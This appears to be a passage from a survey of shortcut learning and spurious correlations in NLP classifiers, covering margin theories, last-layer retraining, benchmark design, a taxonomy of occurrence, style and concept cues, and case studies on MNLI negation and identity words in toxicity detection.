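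Li and colleagues instead train a model to predict the whole text given the label, then choose the label that makes the text most probable. Such a model has to learn more than the cue, because the cue is only a small part of the text. They tested it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, where the cue is a mention of an identity such as a religion or gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% with ordinary training to 61.4%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, which would be a large loss in many applications.

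**Training is slow to correct an early mistake.** In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models use cues even in very easy tasks. In their simplest task, the genuine evidence is a single number that always equals the label, +1 or −1. The cue is another number that equals the label in a share *p* of the examples. The first training step moves the weight on the genuine evidence by 1 unit and the weight on the cue by 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 when *p* is 0.9. Later steps could correct the weight on the cue, but they get smaller as the loss shrinks.

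Nagarajan and colleagues' proof uses exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy. With that loss, the cue's weight in this simple task approaches

½ ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

For a 90% cue this is half of ln 9, or about 1.1, the same quantity as in the log-odds calculation. The weight on the genuine evidence keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of training time. The cue's weight relative to that evidence therefore approaches zero, but halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*.

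To isolate the effect in neural networks, one experiment started with images in which the cue was unrelated to the label. The images in which the cue matched the label were then copied until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained with the copies relied more on the cue, even though the copies contained nothing new.

**A preference for large margins.** An example's *margin* is the size of the model's score for it, with a positive sign if the score favours the correct label and a negative sign otherwise. Cross-entropy falls whenever a margin grows, even if the model already classifies the example correctly. When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, long training moves it towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

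Nagarajan and colleagues found that classifying more examples by their genuine features takes larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority of examples and the genuine features only for the few that the cue gets wrong. They call this a *geometric skew*. The two-number task above has no such skew, and the max-margin solution ignores the cue completely.

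Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their 1,000 training examples has 300 numbers. One is the label itself, one is a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are random noise. A model could be right every time by using only the first number. After ordinary training, a linear model got 100% of the training examples right but fewer than 40% of the test examples with the cue reversed.

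The cue is ten times as large as the genuine evidence, so a weight of 0.1 on the cue affects the score as much as a weight of 1 on the evidence. The model used the cue to fit most training examples and noise to fit the rest, but the noise was useless on new data. In the test set, the model was right on about 90% of examples where the cue agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not.

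Puli and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that very large margins no longer reduced it. In the artificial task, the model then relied on the genuine evidence. On CivilComments, four versions of the change raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. These results support the theory but do not prove that margins caused the original problem. The theory also assumes that the genuine evidence fully determines the label. This is doubtful for toxicity, because readers can disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

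Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that margins are not the whole explanation. They study data that fall into clusters, such as formal negative reviews and casual positive ones. In a linear network with squared-error loss, if the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

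π / (π + σ²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With a small variance of 0.01, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.98 and one holding 5% gets 0.83. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the large cluster has more than six times as much influence. Lim and colleagues show that such a preference can persist even when the loss limits the margins.

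These explanations are compatible, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism accounts for all such failures, even in the simplest tasks. A remedy for one mechanism may therefore leave the others in place.

### Genuine evidence with too little weight

A model that relies on a cue may still have learned the genuine evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model on Waterbirds images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. The same model reached 93.7% on birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a model trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a model trained only on images with matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 94% on grey test images, compared with 38.4% on ordinary ones. Both models trained with matching backgrounds could recognise the birds, but the background often outweighed that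 evidence in their predictions.

Text rarely has an equivalent of a grey image background, so Kirichenko and colleagues tested text classifiers differently. The earlier layers of a network turn a text into a list of numbers, and the last layer weights those numbers to choose a label. The researchers took BERT models after ordinary training, kept the earlier layers fixed, and trained a new last layer on a small dataset with the same number of texts in each group.

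| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (cue: negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (cue: mentions of identities) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Only the last layer changed, so the earlier layers must already have represented the information behind the improvement. The averages are lower, as expected from the log-odds calculation, because the new layer relies less on a cue that helps in-distribution.

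In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods designed to resist cues produce better representations than ordinary training. They used four image datasets and two text datasets, MNLI and CivilComments. Once the models had a new last layer, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training on any dataset. One of these methods was group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. With a new last layer, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%.

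Grunenwald and colleagues' results also fit this account. Both of their methods trained only a final layer on top of the same fixed language model, so the gains of up to 58.1 points came entirely from weighting the same features differently.

A model trained on data with a cue does not always represent the genuine evidence well. The BERT models had already learned from books and Wikipedia, and much of their ability to represent genuine evidence may have come from that earlier training. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of earlier training made a large difference for images. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with two-part pictures, training a new last layer did not recover the genuine evidence well when the cue, a digit, was perfectly reliable and the real task, telling cars from trucks, was much harder than reading the digit.

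Retraining the last layer does not remove all reliance on the cue either. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy remained more than seven points below average accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve worst-group accuracy, but the models remained susceptible to cues.

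### Does in-distribution accuracy carry over?

On many benchmarks, out-of-distribution accuracy rises steadily with in-distribution accuracy from one model to the next, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. One might expect the opposite if cues raise accuracy in-distribution and lower it elsewhere. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that ordinary training, carefully carried out, performed as well as the best specialised methods on DomainBed, their collection of seven datasets for testing how well models handle data from new sources.

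One explanation is that the cues in these benchmarks never change enough to make a model that relies on them less accurate than one that doesn't. In the example at the start of this section, a model that uses the cue along with the genuine evidence is still 94% accurate when the cue agrees with the label 85% of the time in the test data, instead of 90%. A model that uses only the genuine evidence is 90% accurate, so it would score lower on a benchmark with a change of this size.

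*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a change in the data can reliably reveal reliance on cues. It shows that under these conditions, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks do show one, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring the benefit of removing cues.

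*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two ways in which data can change: *diversity shift*, where the test data contain new kinds of input, and *correlation shift*, where the relationship between the cues and the label changes. Training a classifier on restaurant reviews and testing it on film reviews mainly introduces a diversity shift. Testing it on restaurant reviews in which the link between register and rating is reversed introduces a correlation shift. A model can perform well under diversity shift but badly under correlation shift.

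*Spawrious* (2023) criticises existing image benchmarks on similar grounds. It finds explicit cues in only one DomainBed dataset, which contains coloured digits. In another benchmark, of satellite images, the test images are several years newer than the training images, but the cues are not reversed.

Models fail as expected when a benchmark reverses a cue. In Colored MNIST, models classify handwritten digits, and the cue is the digits' colour. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results for three sets of these digits. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in two sets and in the opposite direction in the third. The standard methods were highly accurate on the first two sets but did poorly on the third.

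More training data can help a model learn the genuine evidence even when the cue remains, so a reversed cue doesn't always lower accuracy severely. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares ordinary training on Colored MNIST with training on grey digits, where colour can't mislead the model. With 500 training examples, out-of-distribution accuracy was 69% for ordinary training and 82% for the grey digits. With 2,000 examples, it was 90% and 93%.

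This suggests a complication for Salaudeen and colleagues' argument. Accuracy on the line can appear even when a benchmark reverses the cue, if the models differ mainly in how many texts they can classify correctly without it. Suppose two classifiers use the same cue, which is right 90% of the time, for every text they can't classify otherwise. The weaker one classifies 50% of texts correctly without the cue, and the stronger one 80%. Their in-distribution accuracies are 95% and 98%, and reversing the cue lowers them to 55% and 82%. The stronger model is more accurate in both cases, so the models' use of the cue is visible only in the size of each drop.

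Average accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose the cue behaves as in training for 85% of a test set and is reversed for the other 15%. The predictor that uses the cue scores 0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 64%, or about 91%. That still beats the 90% from genuine evidence alone, and it doesn't reveal that accuracy is only 64% on the reversed examples.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for hidden subsets of the test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Some of the subsets found by their method, OODSelect, contained more than half of the out-of-distribution test set, and the examples in them had recognisable features in common. Because OODSelect searches for this pattern, the results do not show how often a model in use would meet such data,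 but they do show that cues can be harmful even when out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy overall.

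## Deciding which kind a cue is

Zhou and colleagues define three classes of cue but give no test for deciding which class a cue found in real data belongs to. The way they built their benchmark suggests a test. They inserted words to create occurrence cues, rewrote whole texts to create style cues, and attached passages about another subject to create concept cues. You can undo each kind of edit in turn and see which reversal removes the cue.

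### The label comes first

You have to define the label before you can decide which kind a cue is, because the label determines what counts as genuine evidence. If the label is about style, for example, subject matter is the shortcut.

*Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that guess an author's native language. The genuine evidence is how the person writes, but standard classifiers also learned to use what the person writes about, guessing Swedish if a text mentioned Sweden.

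Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, found the same problem in classifiers that tell translated texts from original ones. To measure it, they first use a program to sort the texts into topics without using the labels. They then calculate the share of texts you would get right by giving every text the most common label in its topic. Suppose 350 of 500 texts about farming are translations, and 350 of 500 about fishing are originals. Topic alone then gives 70% accuracy, so a classifier that scores 72% has shown very little skill at recognising translation. Borah and colleagues call the cue-only accuracy of topic a "topic floor".

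### Three questions

Once you have fixed the label, ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Would deleting or swapping a set of words that you could list remove the cue? If so, it is an occurrence cue.
2. Would a paraphrase in a neutral style, with the same meaning, remove it? If so, it is a style cue.
3. Does it disappear only when you drop a subject from the text or change the attitude to that subject? If so, it is a concept cue.

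The table gives the result to expect from each edit.

| Type of cue | Swap the listed words | Paraphrase | Reverse the attitude to the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term or synonym ("anyway") | Removes it | Often removes it | No effect |
| Category (any month) | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
| Register or author | Weakens it at most | Removes it | No effect |
| Concept occurrence (price) | Weakens it | No effect | No effect |
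| Concept correlation (praise for the smell) | Weakens it | No effect | Reverses it |

The order matters because a paraphrase often removes a word like "anyway" along with the style. A paraphrase also can't distinguish a category from a concept, since it preserves both.

A word list drawn only from the training data may be too short. In the framework's benchmark, the category cue is whether a review names a country or a city. The training texts name 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test texts name 46 other countries and 40 other cities. A model that has learned the category can respond to names it never saw in training, so the list has to include those too.

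No list of words can fully cover a concept. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the words most closely tied to certain subjects in Amazon shoe reviews. (This is Yuhang Zhou, not the Yuqing Zhou of the framework.) For size, the words included "small", "sizing", "9m" and "8w". Masking the top ten words for each subject usually weakened the models' reliance on that subject but did not eliminate it. A partial effect suggests a concept cue, although it could also mean that the list is too short. Repeating the test with more words helps to tell which.

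Paraphrasing a text to change its style can also change the opinion it expresses. Yuqing Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how similar the attitudes were in original and rewritten Yelp reviews, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "75% similar". The average was 5.00 for rewrites in the style of Hemingway, 4.12 for Shakespeare and 4.10 for formal English. They consider the rewrites high quality but concede that the correct rating of a middling review might shift. If a model's answer changes after a paraphrase, the cause could therefore be lost evidence rather than lost style, so it is worth having people relabel a sample of the paraphrases.

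**Subjects.** Removing a subject shortens the text, and adding one usually adds an attitude too. When Yuhang Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT add the subject of food to a disappointed review of a zoo, the new sentence described a small café with limited choices, which is a mild complaint. The framework's benchmark avoids both problems when it tests concept occurrence. It pairs every palate review with a passage about either aroma or appearance, chosen regardless of how favourable the passage is, so there is always a second subject and the attitude to it carries no information about the label.

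### Hard cases

Zhou and Zhu call the negation words in MNLI a synonym cue. This seems wrong, because "no" and "nobody" differ in meaning and cannot replace each other in a sentence. They are better described as belonging to a category, words that negate. A list of these words can easily be incomplete. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava check for negation with a list of 21 words that omits "nobody", one of the signs of contradiction in SNLI.

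Deleting a negation word can change the correct label, so a paraphrase is a better test. For example, changing "The man is not awake" to "The man is asleep" removes the word but keeps the label.

**Countries and travel.** A country name is an occurrence cue if swapping the name removes the cue. Travel is a concept, because "Our flight was late and the hotel had lost the booking" is about travel but contains no place name. Texts about a country fall between the two. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues treat "country" as a concept in BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions with accompanying passages, and a passage can discuss a country's parliament or climate without naming the country. Suppose a classifier that predicts writers' native languages is given a text that mentions Sweden, Stockholm and midsummer parties. If it still predicts "Swedish" after you replace all the place names, it is probably using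 the subject.

A dataset can contain both kinds. Zhou and Zhu treat the identity words in CivilComments as a category. Ravuru and Srivastava found six patterns in the same dataset that contain such words, and one that picks up discussion of racism and sexism without naming any of the dataset's identity groups.

Toxicity classifiers may treat African American English as a sign of toxicity. This dialect differs from standard English in both words and grammar. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists distinctive words such as "saditty", for someone who puts on airs, and grammatical features such as leaving out "is" ("She tall") and using "be" for something that happens repeatedly ("They be waking up too early").

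A word list would catch "saditty" but not the missing "is", and adding "be" to the list would also affect standard English. Only a paraphrase removes all of these features, so dialect is a style cue, although it fits neither of the framework's two types of style cue, register and one author's manner. The paraphrase should be "They usually wake up too early" rather than "They are waking up too early", which loses the sense that this happens repeatedly.

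Some research on dialect may partly measure vocabulary or subject matter. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates the dialect of tweets with a topic model, a statistical model based on which words occur together. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) tries to isolate the effect of dialect expressions by controlling separately for categories of words, parts of speech and meaning.

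Deleting words, paraphrasing and dropping a subject can all change a text's length, so the three questions don't clearly show which kind of cue length is. It is better to test length directly by adding or cutting material irrelevant to the label. Length can also accompany a style cue. Yuqing Zhou and colleagues asked for complex sentence structures in the formal rewrites and short, simple sentences in the casual ones, so a model could separate the two registers fairly well by sentence length alone.

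### Cues outside the three kinds

Word overlap is a common cue in tasks with two texts. "The pilot thanked the singer" shares every word with "The singer thanked the pilot" but does not follow from it, so a model that relies on overlap would get this pair wrong. The cue does not depend on any particular word, and you can find it only by comparing the two sentences. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tests six shortcuts on sentence pairs, and three of them are forms of overlap: sharing words in any order, copying an unbroken run of words, and copying a complete grammatical unit.

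Position is the other main omission. If the answers in a question-answering dataset always come from the same sentence of the passage, a model can learn where to look without understanding the question. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) trained models on data in which three shortcuts each worked for every question. The models learned answer position more readily than word matching or answer-type matching.

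Other schemes cover some of these gaps. Du and colleagues present their four biases as representative examples, not a complete list. Their "lexical" bias mainly concerns low-level words such as stop words, numbers and negations, so a director's name fits it less well than "not" does. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of models that learn from examples in a prompt, adds concepts to the same four. Ravuru and Srivastava use the tags "lexical", "structural" and "relational", but only to get a language model to suggest more varied patterns. The later stages of their method don't use the tags.

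| Cue | Zhou and colleagues | Du and colleagues | *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* | Ravuru and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular word | Occurrence | Lexical | Lexical | Lexical |
| Formal register | Style | Style | Text style | None |
| A subject discussed | Concept | None | Concept | None |
| Text length | None | None | None | Structural |
| Overlap between two texts | None | Overlap | Overlap | Relational |
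| Position of the answer | None | Position | Position | None |

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the gaps in their column. Their method needs a rule that a computer can check exactly, and they cannot write one for topic or style. For datasets of single texts, the framework's three kinds plus "structural" would cover most cases. Paired texts also need "overlap", and tasks where the answer is a passage need "position".

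None of these schemes settles whether a feature is a cue at all. Ravuru and Srivastava count derogatory terms such as "idiot" as spurious for toxicity but treat words like "excellent" as proper signals of sentiment. This distinction is hard to defend, because replacing "idiot" with "neighbour" can turn an insult into a harmless remark.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

An insult is evidence that a text is toxic but does not prove it, since people also write "I felt like an idiot". In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He use two probabilities to separate features like insults from irrelevant ones. Both probabilities concern the correct label, not a model's prediction.

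- The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if you replaced the feature.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to texts that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

For a label y, let Y₁ be the correct label of a text with the feature and Y₀ its correct label without the feature. Then:

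PN = P(Y₀ ≠ y | feature present, Y₁ = y)

PS = P(Y₁ = y | feature absent, Y₀ ≠ y)

Suppose you replace "not" in 100 contradictory sentence pairs, and 80 of them stop being contradictory. You then add "not" to 100 other pairs, and 20 become contradictory. The word's probability of necessity (PN) is 0.8 and its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.2. For "Spielberg" in film reviews, both would be near zero. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which is 0.8 for "not". They admit this definition may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any feature.

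These values are averages, and individual texts can differ from them. If one sentence says that a woman was happy and the other says that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", replacing "not" doesn't remove the contradiction. A film title is usually irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in a review that compares another film to *Titanic*.

This distinction cuts across the framework's three kinds, as these examples show:

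| Kind | Irrelevant to the label | Necessary but not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | "Spielberg", for sentiment | "Not", for contradiction |
| Style | Formal language, for a beer rating | Formal language, for whether a letter is suitably polite |
| Concept | Praise for the smell, for the palate rating | Praise for the smell, for the overall rating |

The distinction affects how to test a model. Swapping an irrelevant feature should leave the prediction unchanged, but swapping a necessary one often should change it. Evaluators therefore need texts that have the feature but a different label, and these texts may be difficult for other reasons.

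Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with word overlap. They trained RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI itself but only 56.2% of those in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also require understanding passive sentences and words like "probably" in patterns rare in MNLI, so the lower score reflects unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

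The distinction also affects which remedies work. In another experiment, the researchers compared overlap with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. They balanced the labels so that neither feature predicted them, then trained models on pairs from one group and tested them on pairs from the other. The exclamation marks made little difference to performance, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially when the correct label was entailment.

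A likely reason is that the two groups require different knowledge. A model may only need to know that "whole" and "entire" mean the same when overlap is high, but may need to know that northern Canada is cold when overlap is low. Erasing information about overlap from a model's internal representation lowered accuracy sharply on the most affected group, while erasing the exclamation marks made little difference. A model needs more examples of a necessary feature in varied contexts, but can safely ignore an irrelevant one.

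### Were synonym and concept cues new?

Yuhang Zhou and colleagues had already investigated concept occurrence when Yuqing Zhou and colleagues claimed that nobody had studied it or synonym cues. The earlier study, posted in November 2023, ten months before the framework appeared, tests whether models tie the presence of a subject, such as food, to a label. Yuqing Zhou and colleagues cite the study, but in their introduction they group it with research that mostly adds letters, punctuation or words to texts.

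Yuhang Zhou and colleagues also claim to be the first to study such correlations "at a general concept level". The word "general" matters because Kumar and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that topics mislead classifiers of native language. The framework contributes a more controlled version, in which the shortcut's strength is adjustable and the attitude to the added subject is random.

Whether synonym cues were well known before Zhou and Zhu helped write the framework depends on how one classifies negation words. Gururangan and colleagues tied these words to contradiction in 2018, and *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) describes a 2019 finding that they also predict labels in a fact-checking dataset. These findings show that synonym cues were already well known if negation words are synonyms, as Zhou and Zhu later wrote, but not if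 they are a category.

However, the framework's own synonym test uses the same 15 expressions in training and testing, including "honestly", "to be frank" and "to come clean". Twelve of them contain "honest", "frank", "truth", "candidly" or "speaking", so a model could do well by memorising a few words, without recognising that the expressions have similar meanings. Keeping some expressions out of the training data, as the benchmark does with countries and cities, would better test whether the model has learned the meaning.

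## Occurrence cues: terms, synonyms and categories of words

Single words are the easiest cues to study, because a program can count and swap them. Sets of related words are harder to study, because a model may also respond to words in the set that were not in its training data.

### Names and other single terms

Wang and Culotta began with a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so it is easy to see how much it relies on any word. In film reviews, it gave "Spielberg" a large positive weight and "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, a negative weight even larger than that of "failure". Two annotators then judged many of the most heavily weighted words in four datasets.

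| Dataset | Words judged | Cues among them |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 90 (34%) |
| Reviews of Kindle books | 219 | 119 (54%) |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 113 | 40 (35%) |
| Tweets (toxicity) | 117 | 72 (62%) |

The datasets are small, with roughly 7,000 to 20,000 short texts each, so some of these words may have earned their weights by chance.

To sort words automatically, Wang and Culotta compared each sentence containing a word with the most similar context that lacked it. With labels of +1 and −1, they averaged the difference between the two labels:

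τ = (1/N) Σ (label of the sentence with the word − label of its match)

A sentence with "refreshing" was positive, while its match, with "rare" in the same place, was negative. A sentence with "Spielberg" and its match with "Kevin" were both positive. τ should therefore be far from zero for genuine evidence and near zero for a cue. A second classifier used τ and the closeness of the matches. It ranked a random cue as more suspicious than a random genuine word 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Many of its mistakes involved rare words, for which good matches are hard to find.

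In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcut words without labelling words by hand. They first listed the words that received the most attention from a BERT classifier. They compared two datasets for the same task, such as film reviews and restaurant reviews, and kept the words that mattered in only one of them. This removed words like "great", which matters in both, and kept words like "Spielberg". It also kept words like "delicious", which are genuine evidence about restaurants but rare in film reviews. They therefore replaced each remaining word with near-synonyms and kept it as a suspected shortcut only if the model's accuracy changed.

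Human judges checked the 50 highest-ranked words after each step. The share they considered cues rose from 2% to 4% to 32% for film reviews, and from 18% to 30% to 56% for Yelp. For Amazon kitchen products, it was 78% after the first step and 100% after the second. The kitchen list included brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

The synonym step has two weaknesses. First, some replacements produce strange sentences. Changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped one prediction from negative to positive, but the new sentence referred to keeping "loaf I made fresh", and the bad grammar may have contributed to the flip. Second, the step suits single terms better than sets of words. If a model responds in the same way to every word for baked food, swapping one for another won't change its prediction, and the cue will be mistaken for genuine evidence.

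### What happens to the word inside the model

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses tend to have similar lists. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how a cue changes these lists. They trained RoBERTa on a set of Amazon reviews filtered so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative.

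Before training, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". After training, they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable". The last layer therefore received much the same input from "movie" as from words that express a complaint, such as "flawed".

The model was 95.7% accurate in-distribution. On reviews that contained one of the two words but where the words no longer predicted the label, it was 53.3% accurate. A model that always followed the words would score about 50%. The same model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6%.

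The same thing happened without any filtering in SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, where 92% of the sentences containing "Spielberg" are positive. The name's neighbours changed from similar-looking words such as "spiegel" and "goldberg" to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable".

Chew and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that the representations are sound and only the last layer needs correcting. But their figures indicate that most of the damage was in the last layer's weights. Training a new last layer on unfiltered reviews raised accuracy from 53.3% to 88.9%, recovering about 36 of the 42 points lost. The remaining seven points or so are consistent with damage to the representations.

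Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a cue step by step through GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They planted actors' names in film reviews, always putting one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 reviews, only 72 of which (0.3%) contained a planted name. They then tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, running each with its original name and with each planted name in turn.

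| | Name tied to positive | Original name | Name tied to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive reviews** | 96.8% correct | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| **Negative reviews** | 33.4% correct | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

Much weaker cues also had an effect. In another test, each name appeared in about 25 reviews (0.1%), and only 80% of those had the matching label. Accuracy still fell by four points when the name was misleading. The z-statistic for such a name is (0.8 − 0.5)/√(0.25/25) = 3, well below the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues used when testing thousands of words. A search with that threshold would therefore miss a cue that measurably affects the model.

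Eshuijs and colleagues used *path patching* to find the parts of the model responsible. They ran the model on a review with a planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's output with its output from the second, and measured how much the model's preference between the two labels changed. The largest effects came from a few *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. These heads were in late layers and gave more attention weight to planted names than to neutral ones. Earlier components, especially in the first layer, supplied the information about the name that the heads copied.

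This decision is early only in the sense that the model forms a preference for one label at the name, without using the words that follow. In GPT-2, a word's representation can draw on the words before it but not on those after it. For example, in "I went to see my favourite actor and fell asleep", the representation of the actor cannot reflect the falling asleep. The heads copy the preference from the name to the end of the text, where the model gives its answer.

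Two checks support this explanation. Copying only this pathway's activity from a run with the negative name into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. With the heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. The pathway accounts for much of the effect, but other parts of the model also contribute.

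The researchers turned the finding into a way of detecting cues, *head-based token attribution*. It selects the heads that push the answer strongly towards one label, then gives each word in the text a score:

score of a word = Σ over selected heads (attention to the word × push towards a label that the head would copy from it)

The method needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME, a common alternative that repeatedly alters the text. Both methods separated planted names from neutral ones well, but the new method left a wider gap between their scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. Eshuijs and colleagues tested the mechanism only on names, and they warn that the scores can mislead when a model uses the whole sentence. The relevant information may then collect at the final full stop, which would get a high score without being a cue.

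### Negation in MNLI

Negation words are the best-known set of related words that act as a cue. Crowd workers often used them to write contradictions, and the training data for MNLI show the result. Zhou and Zhu give these counts:

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 | 76% |
| Without one | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 | 30% |

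A rare cue can be reliable whenever it appears and still give low accuracy across a whole dataset when used alone. Negation, for example, appears in only 7% of the pairs. The best rule based only on negation answers "contradiction" when it finds a negation word and "entailment" when it doesn't. This rule is right for 38% of the pairs, compared with 33% for giving the same answer every time. After ordinary training, BERT still does much worse where the cue is misleading, with an average accuracy of 82.4% but a worst-group accuracy of 67.9%.

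The shortcut may not account for all of the 14.5-point gap. Entailment and neutral pairs with negation make up only 1.7% of the training data, and sentences with "not" or "never" may be harder to reason about.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested more directly whether classifiers rely on such patterns. They used a language model to remove a pattern from sentence pairs without changing the relationship between the sentences, and measured how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. BERT relied on three patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both models had trained on the same data.

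Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though its odds ratio for contradiction was 10, far higher than for "never" alone. This may be because the sentences in such pairs often do contradict each other, so the models could have learned to compare them.

### Identity words in toxic comments

The main example of a category cue comes from toxicity detection. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a classifier for comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The researchers listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

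The last column of the table is an estimate from Bayes' theorem. It assumes that 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in their test set, and it is rough because the frequencies are rounded.

| Term | Toxic comments with the term | All comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
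| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

Among identity words, "gay" is a strong cue for toxicity, while "atheist" is slightly less common in toxic comments than elsewhere. Averaging over all identity words would hide this difference.

To measure the effect on a classifier, Dixon and colleagues inserted each term into the same sentence templates, half of them toxic and half harmless, so any difference between terms had to come from the terms themselves. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, used the templates to test the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, Jigsaw's public tool for scoring comments. They calculated how often a toxic sentence about other groups scored higher than a harmless sentence with a given term. For "homosexual", the figure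 was 43% in the first version of the classifier, which means the classifier rated the harmless sentence as more toxic more often than not. The figure rose to 91% in a later version trained with extra harmless examples.

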